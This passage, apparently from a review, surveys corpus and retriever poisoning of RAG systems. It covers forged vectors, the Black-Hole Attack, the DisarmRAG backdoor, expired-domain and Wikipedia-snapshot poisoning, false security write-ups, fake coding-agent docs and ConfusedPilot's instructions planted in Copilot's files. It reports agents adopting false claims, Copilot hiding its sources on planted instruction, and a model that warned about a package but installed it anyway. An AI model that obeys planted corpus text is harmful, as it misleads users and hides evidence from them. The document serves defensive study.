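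One test of the attack used a Raspberry Pi running a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100 answerable questions. For each question, the testers added the same editorial note, which stated that the information was not available, and gave it a forged vector. Without a check on the vectors, the note reached the top three results for every question.

An operator can check a vector by computing it again from the text. The two results rarely match exactly, since different hardware and compressed versions of a model produce slightly different numbers, so the check has to tolerate some difference. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much this tolerance gives away. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and $\theta_c$ the angle between the question and the nearest other passage. The margin is

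$$m(q) = \theta_c - \theta_g$$

and an attacker who may turn a vector by up to $\alpha$ degrees can put the other passage first whenever $m(q) < \alpha$. If the correct passage is 40° from the question and its nearest rival 45°, the margin is 5°. A tolerance of 8° lets the attacker bring the rival to 37°, ahead of the correct passage. A tolerance of 2.5° doesn't.

Real margins are small, with medians between 2.1° and 7.4° across five corpora and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and MiniLM. The next table shows the share of questions for which another passage could take first place. It uses questions about Wikipedia articles and counts only those for which the correct passage originally ranked first. In the "related questions" columns, the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's wording.

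| Tolerated angle | BGE-M3, exact question | BGE-M3, related questions | MiniLM, exact question | MiniLM, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| 2.56° | 24.6% | 4.5% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| 8.11° | 74.9% | 21.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| 25.31° | 100% | 81.2% | 98.4% | 44.0% |

The smallest angle is the difference they measured between two types of processor. The largest is the tolerance needed to accept nearly all genuine vectors from a compressed version of MiniLM.

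Getting a particular harmful text retrieved is harder than promoting whichever passage is already close. With a tolerance of 2.56°, the editorial note reached the top three for 2% of the questions on the Raspberry Pi. With 25.31°, it did so for 94%, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. Most of the lost correct answers became refusals, which rose from 13% to 50%, while wrong answers stayed at about one in ten. The experiment shows that forged vectors can stop a system from answering, but not how often they would produce a chosen false answer.

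Many vector databases also compress the vectors they store, so any check on them has to tolerate the resulting error. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked a FAISS index of 57,638 financial documents that used product quantisation, a method that replaces pieces of each vector with the closest entries from a fixed list. All 60 forged vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the target questions.

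An operator can avoid the problem by discarding the supplied vectors and computing their own. On the Raspberry Pi, this took 42 to 73 seconds for 1,745 passages with MiniLM, a much smaller model than the one in the 29-minute example.

### Vectors for questions nobody has asked yet

A forged vector aimed at one question affects only questions close to that one. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Black-Hole Attack, which can reach most questions without the attacker knowing any of them. The attack places malicious vectors at the centres of groups of stored vectors.

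The embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 to one another. Their average points in the direction (1, 1, 1), which has a similarity of about 0.58 to each, so all three are closer to the centre than to one another. Something similar happens with real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. If points spread randomly around a centre with total variance $m_1$, the squared distance from a point to the centre is about $m_1$, but between two points it is about $2m_1$. Li and colleagues found almost no genuine vectors near the centres, so a vector planted there has little competition.

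The advantage shrinks as a database grows, because some pairs of points are close by chance. Li and colleagues therefore divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and attacked the centre of each. The malicious vectors made up 1% of the database, which would be about 200 forged entries in a wiki of 20,000 passages. PoisonedRAG needs far fewer for one question.

With three embedding models and four types of index, the malicious entries took these shares of the top ten:

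| Dataset | Share of top-ten places | Queries with at least one malicious entry |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65–81% | 87–95% |
| Natural Questions | 46–59% | 69–81% |
| MS-MARCO | 30–58% | 46–75% |

Li and colleagues call the second measure the attack success rate, but it counts retrievals, not false answers. A harmful text also has to make sense as an answer to the user's question, which is difficult when the attacker doesn't know the question. The method seems better suited to spreading phishing links or making a system useless than to falsifying a returns policy.

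The attacker doesn't need to read the target database. In another version of the attack, Li and colleagues collected questions from public datasets, embedded them with the same model as the target, clustered the embeddings, and used the cluster centres to create the malicious vectors. These vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 datasets. On several datasets, this worked better than using the database's own vectors, because questions tend to resemble other questions more than they resemble documents. It worked poorly on the four datasets where questions and documents had very similar embeddings.

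### Databases open to the internet

Some vector databases require no login, so an outsider may be able to write to them directly. In April 2025, UpGuard found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone could reach over the internet, and 406 of them returned data without a login. Chroma leaves authentication off by default. Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little unique data, but some appeared to supply working chatbots, including several for apartment and hotel rentals in and around India.

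UpGuard's survey used commands that list and read collections. It did not confirm write access to these databases, though an unauthenticated Chroma database can allow anonymous changes.

Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*, an undated post that cites a vulnerability from 2024, describes roughly 30 open vector database servers containing corporate or private data. One belonged to a medical chatbot and contained patients' information. Legit Security says its researchers could have modified or deleted data through the same interfaces, but it doesn't report testing this, unsurprisingly, since a test would have meant altering another organisation's records.

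Attackers can also get in through connected software. Legit Security examined 959 public servers running Flowise, a tool for building applications around language models, and found that 438 had a flaw that let anyone bypass the login. Secrets on vulnerable servers included keys for Pinecone, a hosted vector database. An attacker with such a key can get into a database that isn't itself exposed.

Orca Security reports "multiple" open databases on several platforms but gives no count or date. Its researchers found customers' passwords in one database and used the passwords to log in to outside services. Orca doesn't discuss whether the researchers could write to the databases.

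A login requirement can also fail. *Vector Injection?* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes a flaw in Milvus, another vector database, that gave access to the full administrative interface through a management port without authentication. The flaw, published on 11 February 2026, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The notice doesn't establish that anyone used it to poison a corpus.

An intruder's changes might be hard to reconstruct. According to a product survey in *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases appear to have no built-in way to check where stored embeddings came from or to keep a tamper-evident record of later changes.

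### Tampering with the retriever

A supplier who alters the embedding model can produce misleading vectors without access to the index, because the operator's own software will compute and store them. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, use this to address a weakness of earlier attacks, five of which they tested on three language models. In their main comparison, the average success rate of those attacks fell from 77% when the operator's instructions merely asked for a short answer to 27% when the instructions told the model to check the retrieved text and use its own knowledge.

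DisarmRAG changes the retriever so that, for questions chosen in advance, it selects a text the attacker has planted with an instruction to the model not to check. The retriever wouldn't normally select such a text, because it has little in common with a question about returns.

The attacker trains a second network to calculate a small change to the retriever's parameters. The training objective is

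$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ct} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

The first term falls as the embeddings of the target question and the planted instruction move closer to each other than either is to those of similar, harmless texts. The second term rises if the embeddings of the target question and its neighbours move, so most of the movement has to come from the planted instruction, whose embedding no ordinary user relies on. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

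The attack is hard to distribute. An operator has to adopt the altered retriever, which the attacker publishes on a site such as Hugging Face, and the same operator's knowledge base has to take in the planted instruction and several false passages. However, the attacker doesn't need access to the running system, its language model or its system prompt.

Dai and colleagues tested DisarmRAG with two retrievers, three datasets and six language models, which they instructed to be sceptical. They counted an attack as successful only if the response gave the false answer without the correct one. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, DisarmRAG succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier attack. They report success rates above 90% in their abstract, but only 6 of the 36 combinations exceeded 90%, and the lowest rate was 65%. DisarmRAG still beat the earlier attacks in all 36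 combinations, by at least 16 percentage points.

These results come from editing the retriever separately for each question, but a real attacker would publish one file for several targets. When a single edit covered 25 target questions, the success rate was between 78% and 83%.

TrojanRAG, an earlier backdoor of this type, works only if its trigger appears in the victim's query, whereas DisarmRAG responds to the target question itself. Dai and colleagues report that DisarmRAG was more effective than TrojanRAG and harder to detect, though they developed DisarmRAG themselves.

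Operators download retrievers from strangers. Dai and colleagues counted more than 355 fine-tuned versions of bge-m3, a popular embedding model, and a Korean version had over 85,000 downloads. These figures make it plausible that an attacker could spread a poisoned retriever this way, but they aren't evidence that anyone has adopted one.

### Why a safe file can contain an unsafe model

Some older model formats can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them. It doesn't stop DisarmRAG, which edits the retriever's parameters and needs no hidden code. If an edit changes one parameter from 0.4127 to 0.4131, both values are valid, so a format check can't identify the malicious one. The harmful behaviour appears only when the retriever combines its parameters to embed a particular text.

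A digital signature has the same limit here as in a knowledge pack. It can show that someone changed the file after the publisher signed it, but the publisher may be the attacker. Comparing the file with the original model would show a difference, but a legitimate version adapted to Korean or to legal documents would also differ from the original.

Ordinary quality tests may also miss the change, because they are unlikely to include the target question. After an edit for one question, Contriever's retrieval scores on three standard datasets fell by at most 1.13 percentage points. The loss was larger in GTE, another embedding model, where the share of relevant texts found in the top 100 fell from 87.0% to 83.4%. An edit for 25 questions lowered one of Contriever's scores by just over 5 points. An operator could notice losses of this size only by comparing the model with a clean copy, and might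 attribute them to the adaptation that the publisher advertised.

Recomputing the embeddings removes forged vectors, but it doesn't help if the retriever that recomputes them has been tampered with. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't control the model used for checking. An operator who suspects the retriever has to replace it and re-embed the whole corpus, since vectors from two different models are not comparable.

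## How does a compromised supply chain put poisoned text into a corpus?

An operator who protects the index and checks the retriever still has to get documents from somewhere. The corpus supply chain is the route those documents take: the people who write them, the sites that publish them, the datasets that collect them, and the software that fetches and prepares them. Someone who changes a text along this route doesn't need a login to the knowledge base, because the operator's own software will bring the changed text in. (Altered retrievers like the one from Dai and colleagues can spread in a similar way, as downloads that operators install themselves.)

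### From author to index

Suppose an electronics shop has a chatbot that answers questions about warranties. An employee at a laptop manufacturer writes that a model has a 24-month warranty, and the manufacturer puts the page on its website. A data company collects such pages from many manufacturers into a feed. Every night the shop's connector, a program that copies documents from an outside source, fetches the feed. A parser extracts the plain text and splits it into chunks, and the indexing software stores them with their embeddings. An intruder who wants the chatbot to answer "6 months" can intervene at any of these links:

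| Link | What an intruder could change | Which later check could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The claim itself, in an otherwise genuine document | Review by the publisher's editors, or a comparison with an independent source |
| Publisher | The page, or the ownership of the website's address | A comparison with earlier versions, or a check for a change of owner |
| Dataset or feed | Any entry in the collection | A comparison with the live page, or with a hash from the publisher |
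| Crawler or connector | The list of sources, or the text on its way from them | A review of changes to the list, or the same hash |
| Parser | What the software extracts, for instance by means of invisible text | A comparison of the extracted text with the page as people see it |
| Index | The stored chunks, embeddings and metadata | Recomputing the embeddings, or a search for groups of unusually similar texts |

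A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. If the data company hashes each page when it collects it, the shop can detect later tampering with the feed. But if the intruder altered the manufacturer's page before the company collected it, the hash matches the false page and every later copy of it. A false claim that enters this early is therefore harder to catch than one inserted near the end, and it also reaches every other operator who uses the feed.

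Parsers can read hidden text that a person reviewing the document wouldn't see. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites an attack called PhantomText, which hid text in ordinary document formats and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks.

### Whose authority does the text arrive with?

An upstream attacker can get text into the shop's knowledge base without having write access to it. The knowledge base may accept documents from only a few accounts, but the connector has one of them. When the connector copies in the false warranty, the database checks the connector's credentials, which are genuine, and logs the connector as the writer. Only the manufacturer's website could have checked the intruder's credentials, and the shop doesn't control that website.

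An upstream attacker can in some ways do more than the attackers in most published experiments, who can only add text. If the connector syncs the knowledge base with its source, the attacker can also replace or delete true statements by editing the source. However, the attacker can change only pages from that source.

Attack research often assumes that poisoned text can get into the corpus. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that an attacker publishes documents online and a knowledge base later ingests them. To support this assumption, it cites work including *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which measured how an outsider could get bad data into large public datasets.

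### Buying an expired website

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. A user who downloads an image two years after the list was compiled may receive a different image from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for an attack that exploits this difference.

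The attack relies on expired domain names. When the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what every address on that domain returns. The buyer can't change the captions or the list, but doesn't need to know when people will download the images, because every later download will contain whatever the buyer has put there.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked the prices of those that had expired. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could buy enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is roughly 40,000 of the about 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year compiling it, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

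To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each, logged the requests and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in the intended way 60% of the time.

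They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. The only domain that matched those signs had a new owner who was using it to show advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, requires control of a web page for only a few minutes, whereas split-view poisoning requires lasting control. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which dataset builders download. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers quickly undo most vandalism, so a false edit made at a random time will probably disappear before the next snapshot. But an edit made just before the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer undoes it a minute later.

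At the time of the study, copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. This made it possible to predict when the process would reach article $i$:

$$\hat{t}_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is the time the previous one started, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the time the previous one copied the article. If the previous snapshot copied the article nine hours after it started, and the new one starts at midnight, the predicted copy time is 9 a.m. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

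An edit can fail because it comes too late or because a volunteer undoes it too soon. Carlini and colleagues calculated the share of edits that would avoid both problems as

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{i \in W} \big(1 - p_{rev}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{high})\big)\big(1 - \mathbf{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{low}]\big)$$

where $W$ is the set of articles and $a$ shifts all the edits earlier or later. The exact copying time is unknown, but it lies between $t_i^{low}$ and $t_i^{high}$. The first factor is the chance that nobody has undone the edit by $t_i^{high}$. The second is 0 if the edit came after $t_i^{low}$, and 1 otherwise.

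Suppose the snapshot copied an article at some point between 9:00 and 9:40. An edit at 8:50 counts only if it survives for 50 minutes. About a third of the bad edits in the study lasted that long, so this article would contribute about 0.33 to the sum. An edit at 9:10 would contribute nothing, although it might have been made before the article was copied. The best choice of $a$ gives an average of 0.065, so the study estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot.

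The formula is deliberately cautious and allows only one attempt per article. But it ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts, which Carlini and colleagues expect would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They made no edits themselves and worked from 18 months of editing records. Those records show how long a bad edit lasted only if somebody eventually undid it, so the data leave out any false number that nobody noticed.

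Smaller editions were often easier targets, because they take less time to copy and the timing is more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had higher estimates than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%.

### What carries over from training data

Both attacks can work on a knowledge base built from the same kinds of material. Zou and colleagues' Wikipedia chatbot used a snapshot from December 2018, and a false edit captured in that snapshot would still be there today. Split-view poisoning threatens any operator who keeps a list of approved web pages and periodically fetches them again. It may be more serious for text than for images, because someone who buys a help site's lapsed domain controls every word at an address the operator has already approved.

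The $60 figure doesn't apply to the shop's knowledge base, because it is the cost of the cheapest expired domains in a public list of hundreds of millions of addresses. An attacker who wants to falsify laptop warranties needs one of the few domains the shop relies on. The shop may not publish their names, and perhaps none has expired. If one has, buying it could be enough, since the attacks on RAG need one to five texts per question rather than 40,000 images.

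The 6.5% estimate also means something different when so few texts are enough. For training data, the attacker may not care which articles get through, and 6.5% of Wikipedia is an enormous amount of poison. Someone who wants to change the answer to one question cares about one article, and for an average article the estimate amounts to a chance of about 1 in 15 per snapshot. With 24 snapshots a year, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

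$$1 - (1 - 0.065)^{24} \approx 80\%$$

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because editors who keep undoing the same change are likely to block the account or protect the page. But the attacker could pick an article that few people watch.

The operator's refresh schedule affects both whether poisoned text enters the corpus and how long it stays. A snapshot used for training keeps a false edit forever, whereas a knowledge base that copies its sources every night drops the edit at the first refresh after somebody undoes it. Each refresh is also another opportunity for the attacker. Suppose a false warranty stays on the manufacturer's site for one hour. If the shop's connector runs once a day at an unpredictable time, it has a 1 in 24 chance of copying the false version. If the attacker knows that it runs at 2 a.m., the chance is close to 100%, and the chatbot will give the wrong answer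 for the next 24 hours. A connector that ran every minute would almost certainly copy the false page, but would also correct it within a minute of the repair. The attacker therefore benefits most when the connector runs infrequently and on a known schedule.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues propose either copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a while and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimate that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A shop could wait a day for new warranty terms, but some knowledge bases are useful only if they are current.

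### False write-ups for security agents

When somebody discloses a new software vulnerability, the first detailed explanations often appear on blogs and in GitHub repositories, before the vendor publishes any guidance. AI agents that do security work retrieve these write-ups and act on them. *Poisoned Playbooks* tested what happens when one of the write-ups is false. The attacker in the test can publish on public sites but has no access to the agent, its retriever or its memory.

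The agent searched 8,651 security write-ups using keywords and embeddings. Its tasks were 11 "capture the flag" challenges, which are practice targets with deliberate weaknesses, and 11 real vulnerabilities from the public CVE register. For each task, the testers wrote a document with a false claim that would lead the agent to dismiss a real weakness, pursue one that didn't exist, or exploit the right one incorrectly. Each document took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

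In some tests, the model received the false write-up directly, along with the files for the task. In others, the testers added it to a private copy of the knowledge base, and the agent had to find it. They counted the claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something that appeared only in the false write-up. Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro for comparison.

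In the comparison between model families, where no correct write-up competed with the false one, Claude adopted all five false claims, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini each adopted all nine. In the tests on real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three older, well-documented cases, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. It adopted seven of the eight false claims about vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, a claim about the Redis database that an earlier model had adopted, because it had enough background knowledge of Redis.

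*Poisoned Playbooks* explains these results by what the agent can check, and sorts claims into three levels:

- At level 1, the files in front of the agent settle the question, and it rejects the claim once it has examined them.
- At level 2, the files don't settle it but the model may know enough to judge, so newer models reject some claims that older ones adopt.
- At level 3, the claim depends on something that the agent can neither see nor recall, such as how an external program behaves while it is running. The tested models all adopted these claims.

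This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is partly circular. The testers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the model had adopted the claim, so it isn't surprising that the models adopted claims at level 3. The Redis claim moved from level 3 to level 2 when a newer model rejected it. In one practice challenge, all three model families adopted the false claim in the comparison, but an agent that had to retrieve the write-up rejected the claim after reading code that contradicted it. The sample is also small. For seven adoptions out of seven, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 100%.

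The testers also removed correct write-ups from the knowledge base when they needed the false one to have no competition. This is realistic in the first days after a disclosure but much less so a year later. Because they put the documents into the private copy themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often a public site would host such a write-up or how often an operator's crawler would collect it.

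Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't reduced adoption from 100% to about zero in five challenges where it could fall back on the source code. Retrieving several write-ups helped when a correct one existed. Neither measure supplies the missing evidence when a vulnerability is new and the only detailed write-up is false.

### False documentation for coding agents

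Coding agents depend on outside documents in much the same way. Context Hub is an open-source registry of more than 1,000 documents that explain programming interfaces to AI agents. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, the maintainers accept them, and agents fetch them when needed. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a March 2026 test by Mickey Shmueli, who develops LAP, a competing tool.

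Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Both told the agent to install an additional software package that didn't exist. They also told it to name the package as a requirement in the project's instruction file, which later agents and programmers would read. In a real attack, the attacker would register a malicious package under that name. Shmueli served the guides from his own computer and ran Anthropic's coding agent 240 times, with three sizes of model. In each cell, the first figure is for Plaid and the second for Stripe:

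| Model | Added the fake package to the project's requirements | Added it to the instruction file | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | 100% / 100% | 88% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Sonnet | 53% / 35% | 58% / 58% | 48% / 48% |
| Opus (largest) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 38% | 75% / 23% |

Opus never added the package to the project's code or requirements, but for Stripe it often added the false rule to the instruction file, where the next agent might read and follow it. In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package but added it anyway.

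These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the prompts told the agent to look up the documentation and follow it. The test also skipped the step where a maintainer would have to accept the guide. LAP reports that proposed security fixes for Context Hub were waiting without review while changes to documents went through within hours. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a false guide might get in. Shmueli's commercial interest is also a reason for caution, although a script counted the results by searching for the package's exact name.

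Context7, a similar service, had a related flaw, which Noma Security named ContextCrush and disclosed in February 2026. Context7 let people attach custom rules to documentation and passed the rules to agents without filtering them. As the security company PointGuard AI points out, an attacker didn't need access to a victim's system, because Context7 delivered the instructions whenever a developer asked about the affected library. Its developer, Upstash, released a fix the month the flaw was disclosed.

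A wider test comes from Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They altered only the files that explain how to set up a project, then asked coding agents to set it up. These agents read the files directly instead of retrieving them from an index, so the results show how agents treat documentation once they have it. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. Added together, their results show how often the agents avoided or flagged each problem before installing anything:

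| Problem in the setup files | Caught |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package's name | 268 of 270 runs |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted package server at an external web address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a publicly known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

The agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. The harness mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted server on the same machine in all 10 runs with Anthropic's harness, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the external server in none of 10 runs with Anthropic's harness, but in all 10 with GitHub's.

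Every agent refused when the suggestion to install a package came from a program's error message instead of the setup files. The agents evidently could be suspicious, but they rarely were of a project's own documentation. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the same trust by hiding malicious code in the examples bundled with add-on "skills" for coding agents, which the agents copy as if they were official. According to Bagmar and Saraf, this succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time where explicit instructions never got past strong defences.

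### Can software security practices protect a corpus?

Programmers have dealt with compromised supply chains for years. A lock file can record the exact version and hash of every package in a project, a scanner checks the packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, and a digital signature shows who released them. Patil compares corpus poisoning to attacks on software supply chains and proposes signing documents in a similar way.

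So far, these practices mostly cover code. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) observes that existing security frameworks for supply chains don't address instructions in project documentation. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that several tools monitor the code in packages, but none checks the documentation that comes with it. An attacker who can publish a package could make its code malicious, but a false sentence in the documentation is less likely to be detected. An attacker can also combine the two. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a compromised package could plant instructions in a file that OpenAI's Codex reads before it starts work.

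Extending hashes to documents would help against tampering between the publisher and the index, but documents legitimately change. A project can stay on one version of a package for months, whereas a shop wants new warranty terms as soon as they come out. Even harmless changes, such as resizing or re-encoding an image, break a hash match. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images five years after its first download and found that about 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Rejecting every mismatch would have meant losing 1.8 million images. Six of the datasets in their study are now published with hashes anyway.

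A signature works better for pages that change, because the publisher can sign each new version. But a valid signature doesn't show that a page is true, just as it doesn't show that a signed knowledge pack or retriever can be trusted. An employee who writes "6 months", or an intruder who has taken over that employee's account, may get a valid signature for the false page. In Patil's tests, checking signatures alone gave no protection against an insider with a valid key.

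Software has the same problem in a milder form. The vulnerable packages in Bagmar and Saraf's test were real releases with the right names, so they would have passed a hash or signature check. A scanner could still have caught them, because public databases list vulnerable versions. No comparable database lists false statements about laptop warranties, so the shop would have to compare the page with a second source that the intruder doesn't control.

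## How realistic is the assumption of write access?

Nearly every published success rate starts from a corpus that already contains the poisoned text. *ToxicRAG* is unusually open about this. It describes its set-up as a "controlled corpus-write threat model" and leaves the question of whether a real system would grant such access outside its evaluation. For an attacker who starts with nothing, the chance of success is roughly

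$$P(\text{text gets in and stays}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{text is there})$$

and the published attack success rates estimate only the second factor.

The attacker's access to the knowledge base can matter far more than the choice of attack. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an edit to an average Wikipedia article has about a 6.5% chance of ending up in a given snapshot. If the edit then worked as often as a CorruptRAG passage did on Natural Questions (97%), the overall chance of success would be about 6.3%. With a single PoisonedRAG passage (48%), it would be about 3.1%. An employee with upload rights is almost certain to get a passage in, so the same two passages would succeed about 97% and 48% of the time. These figures are only rough because they combine separate experiments, but the difference between the two attackers is large.

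### A dispute about two different systems

Dong and colleagues, who developed MINJA, write that direct access to an agent's memory faces a "tremendous feasibility challenge", because attackers often have no privileged access to it. Zou and colleagues call the knowledge base of a RAG system a "new and practical attack surface". Both claims can be true. An agent's own software normally writes its memory, and a patient or doctor using a hospital agent cannot upload records directly, whereas a document collection is meant to receive documents from people.

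MINJA also makes a demanding assumption, that users share a memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common in existing agents. One of their examples is ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but its name suggests that conversations are used to train a model, not that users' memories are searched for other people. Where memories are separate, they suggest hijacking an account, which they consider far more feasible than obtaining system-level privileges. That argument also makes write access to a knowledge base more plausible, since attackers who can hijack a patient's account can presumably hijack the account of someone who edits the company wiki.

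Zou and colleagues name several ways into a corpus: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a malicious website, or being an insider at a company. They tested none of these and added the poisoned passages to the knowledge bases themselves. For Wikipedia, they cite the 6.5% estimate and conclude that editing a few articles would be enough. But their black-box passages begin with the target question, which would look out of place in an encyclopedia. An attacker would probably have to drop the question, which accounted for much of the attack's success on Natural Questions. Insider access is the easiest assumption to defend, because many employees can already add documents as part of their jobs.

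### Who may write without breaking in?

The answer depends on the collection:

| Collection | Who can add text without breaking in | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Open web corpus | Anyone who can publish a page | The system may never collect the page, and many genuine pages may compete with it |
| Company document store | Any employee who can save and share a file, and sometimes partners or customers | The attacker needs an account, and the file usually carries its owner's name |
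| Curated, reviewed collection | The editorial team | An outsider has to deceive a reviewer, take over an editor's account or alter a source that the team trusts |

An attacker can publish on the open web repeatedly and anonymously for almost no money, but with no assurance that any attempt will work. The system will almost certainly index a file planted in a company's document store, but an employee who plants one risks losing their job. A curated collection has the fewest people with write access, but readers and software may trust its contents more, which would make a stolen editor's account more useful to an attacker than an ordinary employee's account for a shared folder.

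David Sancho of Trend Micro told The Stack that a RAG system is a significant risk if any internal user can change its documents, and that a closed collection is a better basis. He also recommended giving all users read access to everything the model can retrieve. That would stop the system from revealing secrets, but it wouldn't prevent poisoning, which depends on who can write to the collection.

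Many systems mix these collections. A shop's chatbot might search manufacturers' websites, a shared staff folder and a returns policy approved by the legal department. If the retriever ranks documents from all three by similarity alone, a false note in the staff folder can outrank the approved policy, so the legal department's review gives the shop little protection.

### ConfusedPilot: a false file from a colleague

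Most evidence about poisoning comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers build a system and poison it themselves. A demonstration on a commercial product is more informative about access, because the attacker has to work within that product's permissions. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files.

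Their attacker is an employee who can save a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and share it with the victim. The attack works even if the employee cannot read or change the victim's other files. In their example, a saleswoman wants her company to close its operations in a profitable region. A manager has written a genuine report showing that sales rose there, and the saleswoman shares a false one showing that they fell. The sales director then asks Copilot how the region is doing.

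The false report alone didn't work, because Copilot presented both sets of figures with a link to each document, and the director could see that they disagreed. RoyChowdhury and colleagues therefore added instructions to the false report. When they wrote that it took precedence over all other documents, Copilot gave only the false figures. Another sentence made Copilot leave out the citation, so the director couldn't see who had written the report. When they labelled the contents as confidential, Copilot refused to answer, although the director was allowed to see the genuine report.

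ConfusedPilot is thus a prompt injection delivered through a corpus. It shows that an ordinary employee's permissions were enough in 2024, but not how often the attack would work, because RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot's answers took to change and do not give success rates. They invented the company, filled SharePoint with 100 to 500 legitimate documents generated from HotpotQA, and added malicious documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number. Copilot's answers changed to the false figures after 74 seconds in the smallest test and 406 seconds in the largest. When the attacker could read only half of the 500 legitimate documents, the attack still worked but took longer (587 seconds instead of 336, with five malicious files).

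Copilot also kept using a false document after its author deleted it, because the index had not yet been updated. Dark Reading's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024) describes this persistence as one of the attack's dangers. In the tests, it lasted about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted the file and 74 seconds after the attacker removed only the false text. If the director asks just after the file is deleted, the link in the answer leads nowhere, which can confuse an investigation, but the delay is too short to keep an attack going.

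The false claim can also outlive the original report if the director pastes Copilot's answer into a planning memo. Copilot may later retrieve that memo as a source, and the memo's author is innocent. The attacker can then delete the report, and Copilot can still repeat the claim from the memo.

On the *ConfusedPilot* website, the same researchers mainly blame companies that set up access control badly. One of them, Mohit Tiwari, is chief executive of Symmetry Systems, a data security company, so he has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. The diagnosis also fits the example poorly, because the saleswoman used permissions the company meant her to have. Stricter permissions would let fewer people do the same. But the researchers concede that a perfect hierarchy of access is very hard to build, and any company that lets staff share documents will have some people in her position.

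### What has changed in Copilot since then

Microsoft (2025) describes several defences against hidden instructions. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, for example by inserting a special character between words. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained to recognise known injection techniques. Microsoft also blocks some of the routes by which an injected instruction could send data out of the company.

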